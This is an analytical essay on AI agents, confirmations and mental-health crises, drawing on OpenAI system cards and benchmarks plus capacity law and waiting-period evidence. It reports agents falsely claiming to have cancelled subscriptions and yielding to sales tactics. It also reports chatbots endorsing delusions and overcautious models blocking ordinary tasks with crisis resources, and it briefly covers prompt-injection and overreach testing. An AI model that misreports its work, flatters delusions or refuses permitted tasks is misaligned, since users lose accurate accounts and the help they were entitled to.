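In an illustration based on use within OpenAI, 10,000 actions led to 720 requests for approval, all of which would have interrupted someone without the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent did more than its task called for, including irreversible operations, and 99.3% of cases in three categories of prompt injection.

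Fewer interruptions could indirectly help a person in crisis, because a question that comes up three times is more noticeable than one that comes up 720 times. But the reviewer also approves risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. That makes sense for a programmer who wants to delete an old database. The depressed woman has explicitly asked for her photographs to be deleted, so a reviewer following the same principle would allow it, and she might not even see a question. These details describe Codex, and the check in dots may treat such requests differently.

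### A fingerprint for every purchase

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released on 13 November 2026, is stricter about purchases. It lets an agent pay by card, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says every purchase requires a security check. It is available at first to dots users in the United States with the more expensive Pro subscription.

Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves them with something like a fingerprint or a face scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed.

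A face or fingerprint check protects well against a thief or a hijacked agent, because neither has the user's face or finger. It should also stop the violent partner in the leaving-home case from shopping in the woman's name with her passwords alone, unless he has registered his own fingerprint on her phone. But the check shows only who is approving, so the manic man can pass it at 3 a.m. as easily as when he is well.

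Three weeks later, the record of approvals could help him work out what he bought. It may also weaken any claim that he never authorised a payment. Purchases through the wallet keep the card's usual protections for eligible disputes.

Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases without asking, within limits the users set on spending, categories or time periods. A low spending limit set in advance could cap a spending spree, but several small purchases within the limit could still go through without the user seeing any of them first.

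Some businesses refuse agents altogether. United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets, and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan also block agents. If the man's savings are at Schwab or JPMorgan, his agent can't move them even if he approves the transfer, though he can still sign in and make it himself.

### How often agents ask

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a predecessor of dots that worked mainly through a browser, and published unusually specific figures on confirmation. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI trained the agent to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The table compares the agent with two versions of Operator, an earlier agent.

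| What OpenAI measured | ChatGPT agent | Operator 4o | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asked before a financial transaction | 100% | no figure | no figure |
| Asked before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% | no figure | no figure |
| Asked before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100% | no figure | no figure |
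| Refused a high-stakes financial task, such as a transfer between accounts | 89.0% | 92% | 98% |

OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. So the agent was already very good at asking in 2025, at least on OpenAI's own tests, and close to perfect when money was involved.

Refusals offer a different kind of protection because they don't depend on the user's answer. If ChatGPT agent behaved as it did in the test, it would refuse about nine in ten orders like the manic man's. It would also refuse the same transfer from someone who was well. ChatGPT agent is newer than both versions of Operator but refused less often than either, so this protection had weakened.

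OpenAI also had a feature called Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as the user's email or bank, if the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation. OpenAI meant it as a way for users to supervise the agent, but it would also have stopped the agent if a drunk user had asked it to close a list of accounts and fallen asleep halfway through. Dots, by contrast, are always on and are meant to work without the user watching.

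OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on avoiding accidental destruction of data and on asking users for confirmation when a model operates a computer. The destruction test measures whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids accidental damage. A model could get a perfect score on this test and still erase ten years of photographs on request, because that deletion would be intentional.

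### What a confirmation can catch

Confirmations do little when the user intends the action, and OpenAI's list of safeguards for ChatGPT agent is consistent with this. OpenAI lists confirmations as a protection against prompt injection and the agent's mistakes. For the third risk, a user who asks for something harmful, it lists Watch Mode and training the model to refuse, but not confirmations.

A little arithmetic shows why better asking can't solve the problem. The share of harmful orders that confirmations stop is the share for which the agent asks, multiplied by the share of those that the user then rejects:

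orders stopped = rate of asking × rate of rejection

When almost everyone says yes to a confirmation, it hardly matters whether an agent asks nine times in ten or every time. Suppose 100 people in manic episodes order ruinous payments, and 2% of those asked to confirm change their minds. An agent that asks 91% of the time stops 1.8 payments on average, and one that always asks stops two. If the agent has instead misread the orders, most users, perhaps 90%, will reject the plan when asked, so always asking raises the number stopped from about 82 to 90. These rejection rates are invented, but always asking adds little at any low rate.

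The rejection rate won't be equally low for everyone. A confirmation can help someone who is missing a fact. A man with dementia who orders the same payment twice may cancel it if the screen shows that he paid the same person yesterday. A drunk user may notice that he typed an extra zero. A confirmation could also help a depressed person who is unsure about deleting photographs, particularly if it states that they can't be recovered. It is likely to help least when the person is certain, as people often are in mania and psychosis.

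The approval cards in ChatGPT show the app and the proposed action. For an irreversible action, a designer could add what the user will lose and how long they can still recover it. The extra information would take a healthy user a few seconds to read, so it might be worth including even if it persuades only a few people.

### When approving becomes a habit

Even a well-written message doesn't help a user who no longer reads it. Digital Applied cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of those about a site's security certificate. It also cites a 2020 review in *Frontiers in Psychology* for the finding that attention to a warning starts to decay after two or three exposures.

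Design seems to make a large difference, since Akhawe and Felt found that Firefox users clicked through only about a third of the equivalent warnings. Browser warnings are also an imperfect comparison, because they interrupt people who are trying to reach a page and are often false alarms. An agent's question is about something the user asked for, which if anything gives the user more reason to expect that "yes" is the right answer.

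Trębacz and colleagues saw similar habits among people using Codex. Users approved commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lacked expertise or were tired of reviewing. Some switched to a mode with no restrictions. A sizeable minority of users at OpenAI itself had told Codex to run any command beginning with "python", the name of a programming language, which lets it do almost anything. These people were presumably in a normal state of mind and wanted to get on with their work.

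The recordings described in the previous section give a rough idea of how quickly approving requests could become a habit. Software that asked before every action with a lasting effect would have interrupted each ordinary task about 1.6 times on average. Someone who gives an agent one such task a day would see nearly 600 requests in a year, almost all of them for things they wanted. By the time a crisis begins, they may tap "approve" automatically. This is a good reason for agents to ask rarely, and only before actions that can't be undone.

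### Asking the right question and reporting the truth

Asking less often is safe only if the agent can tell which questions matter. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested this with a simulated website and a simulated user, both scripted programs. The agent had to book or buy something, such as a flight or a laptop, while following the user's standing instructions, which included staying within a budget, sharing only the personal details a service needed, and asking before sharing two specific details.

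Liu tested agents in 192 situations, each in ten forms. One form was a plain control, and each of the others made one change, such as adding a countdown, a sponsored listing or a form that asked for unnecessary information. An agent succeeded only if it made the right choice, protected the user's details, stayed within its authority and reported accurately what it had done. Liu counted unnecessary questions separately, because an agent could otherwise do well by asking before every step.

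A simple program with fixed rules succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question. A second program, which asked before every step, also always succeeded but asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. The 17 language models did much worse, with success rates from 2% to 82%. Models that asked a lot did not necessarily ask when they should. The more successful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this came from the smallest models, which got stuck repeating themselves, but the pattern remained when Liu left out the two models that did this most.

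The models sometimes failed to consult users who had directly asked to be consulted. In 22% of the control runs, they submitted a detail that the user had wanted to approve first. In another version, the user had noted in their stored preferences that they were unsure about something and wanted the agent to ask before booking, but the models asked in only 46% of these runs. Telling two of the models to ask when unsure raised their success rates by three and four percentage points, which could have been chance.

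Liu also tested 288 cancellation scenarios. In some, the website simply cancelled the subscription. In the others, it tried to keep the user by making them feel guilty, offering a discount, suggesting a pause and presenting an exit survey. The user made the same request to cancel each time, but in half of the scenarios with these obstacles, the user had also ruled out any offers in advance.

With that extra sentence, none of the 1,343 obstructed runs ended with the agent accepting a discount or a pause. Without it, 168 of 1,343 did, 58 by accepting an offer and 110 by choosing a pause. Only four models accepted either, and one of them, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, did so every time.

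A pause might be the best outcome for someone who is cancelling everything during a depressive episode, because they can resume the subscription later. But the agents chose it because they gave way to a sales tactic, not for the user's sake. The same weakness could lead an agent to accept an expensive new contract.

The agents' reports to their users were more worrying. In 184 of the 440 obstructed runs that left the subscription active, the agent said it had cancelled it. One very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, made 108 of these false reports, and six other models made the remaining 76. Nine of the 17 models cancelled successfully in every obstructed run.

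A false report costs an ordinary user some subscription fees. In the leaving-home case it could be far more serious, because the woman would leave believing an account was closed while her partner could still read it. It would also mislead someone recovering from an episode who relies on the agent's messages to find out what they did. The agent's software could guard against this by checking the website after a cancellation rather than trusting the model's report.

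Liu tested only models whose developers have released the weights, so the figures don't show how Muse or a dot would perform. The scripted user is also very unlike a person in crisis because, as Liu notes, it always answers correctly and never tires. In this benchmark, getting the user's approval is a good way for an agent to find out what the user really wants, but it may not be when the user's judgment is impaired.

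### Tests and laws about crises

OpenAI tests how its models handle people in distress. Its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent reports that 90.8% of the agent's outputs were safe in a set of difficult conversations about self-harm intent. The score is for conversational outputs, and the card reports the confirmation tests in another section. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise covers safe behaviour by agents in one section and simulated conversations about mental health in another, under health.

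High scores on both kinds of test wouldn't show that an agent handles the combination well. A more useful test would connect the agent to a working account and simulate a user with signs of a manic or depressive episode. The user would then request something usually harmless, such as closing the account. Researchers would need to record what happened to the account as well as what the agent wrote, since an agent can reply compassionately and still delete the account. They would also need to include healthy users making the same request, to see how often the agent obstructed them.

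The first laws on chatbots and suicide also regulate conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires such companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. As passed, neither law requires a company to hold a payment or delay a deletion.

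Both laws cover AI companions, and California's excludes bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Whether a personal agent counts would depend on how it behaves, since some people will chat with the same agent that handles their bills. Even if it does, the company could comply by showing a helpline number, and the agent could still close the user's accounts a minute later. Nothing the depressed woman writes would trigger the protocol, because she is polite and gives no reason for her order.

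## Can an agent tell that a person's judgment is impaired?

To protect the depressed woman, an agent would have to infer her state of mind from one short, polite message and whatever else it knows about her. Clinicians and courts have far more information when they make this kind of judgment.

### What clinicians and courts look for

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed the best-known account of decision-making capacity, which divides it into four abilities: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that those facts apply to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. The man who wants to send his savings to a stranger's venture at 3 a.m. expresses his choice clearly. He can probably explain that most new ventures fail, so he understands the facts. But if he is certain that this one can't fail because he has a gift for spotting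 success, he doesn't appreciate that the risk applies to him.

In England and Wales, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make the decision. Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, and communicate a decision. Someone who can't do one of these is unable to make the decision. The Act doesn't list appreciation separately, so a court would probably consider the man's certainty when it asked whether he could weigh the information.

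Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a short public guide, explains that assessors judge each decision separately. The man may therefore be unable to decide about his savings tonight but able to order dinner. According to Chantler's *A Practical Guide to Assessing Mental Capacity* (2021), the same test covers most legal decisions, although older rules made by judges may also matter for wills.

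The Act begins with principles that make it hard to overrule someone. Others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they don't. They can't treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed. An unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity. The moral basis for that rule also matters for how agents should behave. Anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether a less restrictive course would work.

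These principles are a useful standard for software, although Parliament didn't write them for it. An agent that blocked every foolish-looking payment would be treating unwise decisions as proof of incapacity. But an agent could act on the duty to help, and one practicable step would be a confirmation that spells out what the man stands to lose.

### Why mania is hard to judge face to face

People in a manic episode can often remember the facts, talk fluently and answer every objection, which is most of what an assessor asks of them. The episode changes how much the risks matter to them, but an assessor who has never met them can't easily tell, because some people have always been generous or reckless with money. A person may also stay composed for a half-hour interview and then go back to a night of spending.

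Impairment is even harder to detect in written messages. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) describes manic speech as pressured and often full of jokes and puns, which in writing could be mistaken for a very good mood. It adds that only a few studies have used automated methods to examine language in bipolar disorder.

Experts also disagree with one another when judging crisis conversations. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians checked the same chatbot replies against a list of things a good reply should do. Their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed least on whether a reply had identified the crisis (75.1% of the time), partly because they hadn't settled whether the reply had to name the distress openly. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses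 in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed 71–77% of the time.

These figures measure agreement about replies, so they don't show how often two psychiatrists would agree about the manic man's capacity. But they limit what anyone can expect from a detector, because developers train and test detectors on expert labels, and a detector can't match all the experts when they disagree.

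### How many users might be affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put those shares at roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

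OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can alter the estimates considerably. The estimates also depend on OpenAI's own detection, so the 0.15% leaves out anyone whose messages look normal, such as the depressed woman.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues cited OpenAI's figure of 0.07% alongside their own count in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026). They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre and found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. This group is narrower than OpenAI's because it includes only cases in which a clinician noticed the chatbot use and recorded it.

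### How well models recognise a crisis

The easiest test is a single message that states the problem. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts that mental health professionals had labelled for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse and similar dangers. The three best models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each found 87–88% of the labels. Combining their answers by vote raised this to 90%. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, found 65%.

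Even the best result missed about one label in ten, although the posts were often explicit because people wrote them to ask strangers for help. About two thirds of the posts described a crisis, a far higher share than an agent would encounter. No category covered mania or psychosis.

The benchmark includes domestic violence, so a model would be right to label messages from the woman in the leaving-home case as a crisis. But if her agent then treated "in crisis" as "unable to decide", it would delay an order from someone whose judgment is sound.

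Indirect signs are harder to catch. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) sent 2,046 messages to five models, each with no earlier conversation. The models generally handled explicit disclosures well, but all five were weak when the risk was indirect or ambiguous. The same seems true of delusions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes simulated tests in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions when users expressed them subtly.

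Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis, and the weakest met 20.2%. Overall scores, which also covered skills such as calming the person and directing them to help, were lower for conversations with several turns (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%), although a longer conversation should in principle help by providing more evidence. The researchers couldn't establish why, and most of the longer conversations had only three user messages.

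Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, looked at a much longer period. They wrote 30 daily messages from a man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep and who slowly becomes psychotic. They sent the same script to 15 models in late 2025, and four psychology students rated the replies. Four of the models never raised the possibility of a mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26.

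A warning can come too early. Sterna and colleagues classed Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction as premature because the script starts with only mild oddities. Each model had only one conversation, and newer models may well do better. Still, a three-week difference between models matters a great deal if the user can order payments during those weeks.

OpenAI is more optimistic about its own models. It says its October 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines an earlier case, in which Allan Brooks and ChatGPT exchanged over a million words and Brooks came to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him, so software could have found signs of trouble in those messages alone.

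### When a model notices but carries on

Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee a different response. In many DistressBench conversations, models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, but in 35.3% of these they left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap in 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. Each conversation involving a delusion was paired with one in which the user was equally distressed but not deluded. When asked to rate the user's distress, the models recognised it at similar rates in both. But during the most dangerous stage of the conversations, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user towards help in 37.2% of its replies when there was no delusion and in only 8.3% when there was.

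The more often these weaker models had accepted the user's premises, the less likely they were to intervene later. This is a concern with personal agents, which may help with a project for weeks before the user orders a payment for it. A separate model reading the history for the first time might be less influenced by the earlier replies, though the study didn't test this.

Aquilina and colleagues also had the four open-weight models, which anyone can run, check for delusions before each reply. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages without a delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of those with one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better in the main test, endorsing the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, so the best current models may recognise many obvious delusions. But the simulated users had spiritual beliefs, thought the AI was sentient or depended on it emotionally,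 and none believed that a company was spying on them.

Mania has had less attention. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a chatbot missing it badly. When a man in a manic episode asked ChatGPT whether he could become a billionaire by sharing his new insights, it told him that he had "a billion-pound brain".

These studies measured whether models notice distress, danger or delusion. None tested whether a model can judge a person's capacity to make a particular decision, and people who are distressed, in danger or delusional can still decide soundly.

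### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector reads a week of messages from a million users, and OpenAI's 0.07% is the true share in a manic or psychotic state. Then 700 of those users are ill and 999,300 aren't. Assume also that the detector flags 90% of those who are ill (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

The detector flags 630 of the 700 people who are ill. It also flags 1% of the others, which is 9,993 people. The share of flagged users who are truly ill is then

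630 / (630 + 9,993) ≈ 5.9%

Even with a detector that sounds excellent, about 94 of every 100 alarms are false. Across 800 million users, it would wrongly flag about eight million people a week. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Measured accuracy can be much worse. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models 678 partial transcripts of interviews with 373 people. Most of the participants met the criteria for a high risk of developing psychosis. The most accurate model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a sensitivity of 93% but a specificity of only 58%. At those rates, only about one in 650 flagged users would be ill. The comparison is rough, because the interviews assessed early risk and the participants weren't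 typical users. But trained interviewers had asked the participants directly about unusual experiences, which an agent booking a flight wouldn't do.

If a user has said, while well, that they have bipolar disorder, the starting chance of an episode is much higher than 0.07%. Several signs together are also stronger evidence than one. The table below adds a sudden jump in spending and then several nights of activity. It assumes that the jump in spending occurs in 60% of people who are ill and 5% of others, that the nights of activity occur in 70% and 10%, and that the signs are independent.

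| What the agent relies on | Flagged users who are truly ill | People who are ill and get flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The detector alone, for all users | 6% | 90% |
| The detector and a jump in spending | 43% | 54% |
| The detector, a jump in spending and several nights of activity | 84% | 38% |
| The detector alone, for users with a known history, if 5% are in an episode | 83% | 90% |

Requiring all three signs makes an alarm fairly trustworthy but misses 62% of the people who are ill. The real gain in trustworthiness would also be smaller, because the signs aren't independent. Someone moving house may spend heavily, stay up late and write excited messages in the same week.

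Knowing a person's psychiatric history seems to help the most, but a detector may still mistake the lively weeks that people with bipolar disorder have when they are well for mania. If it wrongly flagged 5% of these weeks instead of 1%, the 83% in the table would fall to 49%. Many people also have no relevant history to report. Of the 28 patients Bergson and colleagues found, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, although 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point.

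An agent could instead look for signs of impairment only when someone orders something irreversible with a lot at stake, rather than judging every user every week. A person sending their life savings to a stranger at 3 a.m. is more likely to be manic than a user picked at random, so the order itself is evidence of impairment. How much more likely is unknown, and many such orders will come from people who are well. On these numbers, an alarm could justify an extra question or a clearer warning, but it would be poor grounds for refusing the order.

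### What an agent sees and what it misses

A bank clerk might see a customer for five minutes. An agent may have months of messages and access to the user's email, calendar and shopping accounts, so it can notice changes that a clerk can't.

| What an agent may notice | What it could be a sign of | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders at 3 a.m., several nights in a row | Mania, or sleeplessness in depression | Night shifts, a new baby, travel |
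| Much longer or faster messages than usual | Mania or intoxication | Good news, or dictating instead of typing |
| Large purchases across several shops | Mania | A wedding or a house move |
| Many accounts closed at once | Depression or a delusion | Leaving a violent partner |
| The same order given twice | Dementia | A slow page that made the user try again |

The agent could find the most evidence in the manic man's case, because his sleep, spending and messages have all changed within days. The depressed woman's only sign may be that she is writing less, which could just mean she is busy.

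A clerk can see that a customer is trembling, hear slurred speech or smell alcohol. The clerk may have known the customer for years, or notice a companion who answers every question for them. An agent that works through text usually has none of these cues, and it can't ask a relative in the queue whether everything is all right. It may not even know who is typing. Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), a summary of an article in the health publication STAT, notes that the shift from text to voice has begun. A voice agent could pick up slurred or racing speech, although the article predicts that voice will increase the threat to mental health overall.

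An agent sometimes has no way to check the ordinary explanation. Zhu and colleagues looked at the 15 cases where the models' scores were furthest from the researchers'. In just over half, the models had treated unusual but normal experiences, such as mistrust after something bad had happened, as symptoms. The woman in the leaving-home case might well tell her agent that someone is tracking her phone and reading her messages. This is true, but the same belief can be a symptom of psychosis.

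### The risks of monitoring

An agent can notice that someone is behaving unusually tonight only if it keeps a record of how they usually behave. Even without a diagnosis, a log of someone's sleep, spending and mood is close to a medical record, and most people with such a log will never be ill. The log is dangerous for the woman in the leaving-home case, because her partner knows her passwords and could use a note that she "may be paranoid" to persuade others not to believe her.

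Checking alarms by hand would mean letting strangers read these conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. One former reviewer felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. A team that size could not come close to checking eight million false alarms a week.

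A false alarm can also stigmatize the user. If the agent stores the flag, a user who was merely excited about a new job may face extra questions for months. People with a diagnosis would face them most often, even when they are well, because their history makes the agent quicker to suspect an episode. Errors may also be more common for some groups. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Llama-3.3-70B reported symptoms 18 percentage points more often for non-binary participants than for men, although few participants were non-binary.

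Too much caution can harm even a person who really is distressed. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) found that models interrupted simulated therapy exercises with crisis resources and false reassurance. If a depressed user asked an agent with the same habit to pay an overdue bill, it might give them a helpline number and leave the bill unpaid.

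Users would also adapt. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reports that people said they had turned to AI in a crisis to avoid stigma or burdening others, and notes that people may disguise their distress. If mentioning a sleepless night makes the agent slower to act, a manic user may stop mentioning it, start a new conversation or switch to an agent that doesn't ask. A depressed user may learn to give a plausible reason for deleting everything. Detection would then work worst on people who had been ill before and knew what the agent looked for.

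People might have less reason to hide if they chose the monitoring themselves while well and named their own early signs of relapse. They could also limit what the agent records. For example, someone whose episodes always begin with lost sleep might let it watch only for orders placed at night.

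## Do cooling-off periods and waiting periods protect people?

An agent that can't reliably detect mania or depression in its users could delay certain orders for everyone. Consumer law and gun law already do something similar. A waiting period is a delay before a decision takes effect, so someone who changes their mind in time has nothing to undo. A cooling-off period starts after the decision takes effect, and the person may withdraw until it ends.

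### The main consumer rules

The FTC issued its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972 to deal with unfair and deceptive door-to-door selling. Some people sign just to end the visit, because a salesperson in their home is hard to get rid of. The rule lets buyers cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. Saturday counts as a business day, so someone who signs on a Friday normally has until the following Tuesday night, according to the FTC's advice to consumers.

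Buyers can cancel without giving a reason by signing and posting one of the two cancellation forms the seller had to give them. The seller then has ten days to refund the money. The rule covers sales at home, at work, in student dormitories and in temporary venues such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, but not sales under $25 at home or under $130 at a temporary venue. It also excludes property, insurance, securities, and anything sold entirely online, by post or by telephone.

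The European Union's right of withdrawal is much broader. Consumers can withdraw from most distance contracts, including those made online, within 14 days, again without giving a reason. The concern here is missing information more than pressure, since online shoppers can't handle the goods before paying. The 14 days start on delivery for goods and when the contract is made for services. If the trader never mentions the right, the consumer gets up to 12 extra months.

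These protections don't cover some purchases, including custom-made goods, perishable goods and certain hotel bookings, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Consumers also lose the right to cancel a digital download once it has begun with their consent, and they can't cancel financial products whose price depends on the markets.

Exercising the right of withdrawal used to take some effort. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* describes consumers searching for forms, drafting emails and finding their way through customer support. A 2023 directive (text on EU Monitor) therefore requires traders who sell through an online interface to provide a withdrawal function. Customers should find it on the website or app where they bought the product, according to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026). Heywood's *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer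 online contracts from June 19 2026* explains that customers first withdraw and then confirm the withdrawal. The requirement also applies to sellers outside the EU who target EU consumers.

A directive binds governments rather than shops, so each country had to pass its own law by 19 December 2025, and the new duty was due to apply from 19 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Consumer Law* reports that Germany adopted an act to take effect on that day. In June, Belgium still had to write the duty into national law, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *The online withdrawal button* (2026). A shopper in a country that missed the deadline can't normally enforce the directive against a private company, but the older 14-day right still applies.

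### Why people need the time and often don't use it

Anger, fear and suicidal impulses can drive people to act against their longer-term interests, but these states tend to pass. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) starts from this argument for delay. It cites a study that found 10% more domestic violence after the local American football team lost a game it was expected to win.

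People in the grip of a strong feeling have trouble imagining how they will see things once it fades, a mistake the psychologist George Loewenstein called a hot-cold empathy gap. A man sending his savings away at 3 a.m. may sincerely believe that he will be just as pleased with the decision next month. Calm people make the opposite mistake and underestimate how strong the feeling will be, which may be why few of them arrange protection in advance.

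A cooling-off period gives people time to change their minds, but they still have to act to withdraw, and many put it off. Some have grown attached to what they bought. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted roughly twice as much to sell it as other students would pay. Other buyers don't know that they can withdraw. According to Mondaq, the EU's new withdrawal function is partly meant to make that right better known.

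There is little direct evidence on how often people withdraw. Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, surveyed sellers bound by cooling-off rules and reported in 2014 that few of their customers cancelled. Most customers could have been happy, or they could have forgotten or never read the form. The cancellation rate also doesn't measure any effect on sellers, who may push less hard if they know the customer can cancel. To find out whether the right to cancel changes outcomes, researchers would need to compare similar sales with and without it, and nobody seems to have done this well.

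Inertia doesn't always stop people from reversing a purchase, though. Online shoppers in Europe return many clothes because the shops expect it and often supply the return label.

A waiting period can protect people who regret a purchase but wouldn't get round to cancelling it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people regret a purchase within a few days and only 20 of them would cancel it. A cooling-off period helps those 20. If the purchase instead goes through only when the buyer comes back and confirms it, the other 80 are protected too, because they don't have to do anything. The difference should be largest for people with depression, who often can't face opening a letter, let alone writing one. But some healthy people will also forget to confirm and lose something they wanted.

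### What handgun laws show about delay

The best evidence on whether delay prevents serious harm comes from American gun law. Some states make buyers wait between paying for a gun and collecting it. In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia required a wait for all firearms, and four more states required one for certain types, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

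Luca and colleagues collected every change to these laws from 1970 to 2014 and compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years. Their model was

r = α + λ + βW + γB + δ′X + ε

Here r is the logarithm of the death rate in a given state and year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period that year and 0 if it didn't, and B does the same for background checks. α accounts for permanent differences between states, λ accounts for whatever affected the whole country that year, and X contains things like poverty and alcohol consumption. ε is the remaining variation. β is the number of interest, and because r is a logarithm, a β of about −0.19 corresponds to a fall of about 17% in the death rate.

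The researchers found that gun homicides fell by 17% with waiting periods. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, depending on which other factors they accounted for. They then looked at the years around 1994, when a federal law called the Brady Act forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait. This is a better test because those states hadn't chosen the policy themselves. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides fell by 6%.

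The suicide result is the one that matters for a depressed user, and it was the less stable of the two. It did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state to have its own long-term trend, and some versions of the analysis suggested that a few people had switched to other methods. Edwards and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which deaths the laws prevent. UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* reports that they found delays reduce suicides but not homicides.

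Later studies have mostly agreed with Edwards on suicide, finding that waiting periods reduce it modestly. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) found that the benefit came largely from adults aged 21–34, whose gun suicides fell by 6.1%, and that it weakened with age. A 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall.

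Those last two figures allow a rough check on whether people switched to other methods. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that guns accounted for 53% of American suicides in 2020. If nobody had switched, a 5% fall in gun suicides would have reduced all suicides by about 2.7%. The actual fall was 2%, which suggests that most of the people protected by the wait did not kill themselves another way.

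The largest estimate comes from Wisconsin, which repealed its 48-hour wait in June 2015. In *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, Powell (2026) compared states with weighted blends of other states whose trends had closely matched theirs before the repeal, and estimated that the repeal raised handgun suicides by about 30% over the next four years. I wouldn't put much weight on that figure alone, but even a much smaller rise would be consistent with the other studies.

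The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and Wisconsin's rate was already rising. The paper also attributes over half of the estimate to Indiana and Mississippi, which aren't on its list of comparison states, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, rated five of the six reviews on firearms as critically low in quality. The most recent review linked firearm restrictions to fewer suicides, but noted small effects and serious weaknesses in the methods. The most reasonable estimate seems to be a fall of a few per cent in gun suicides.

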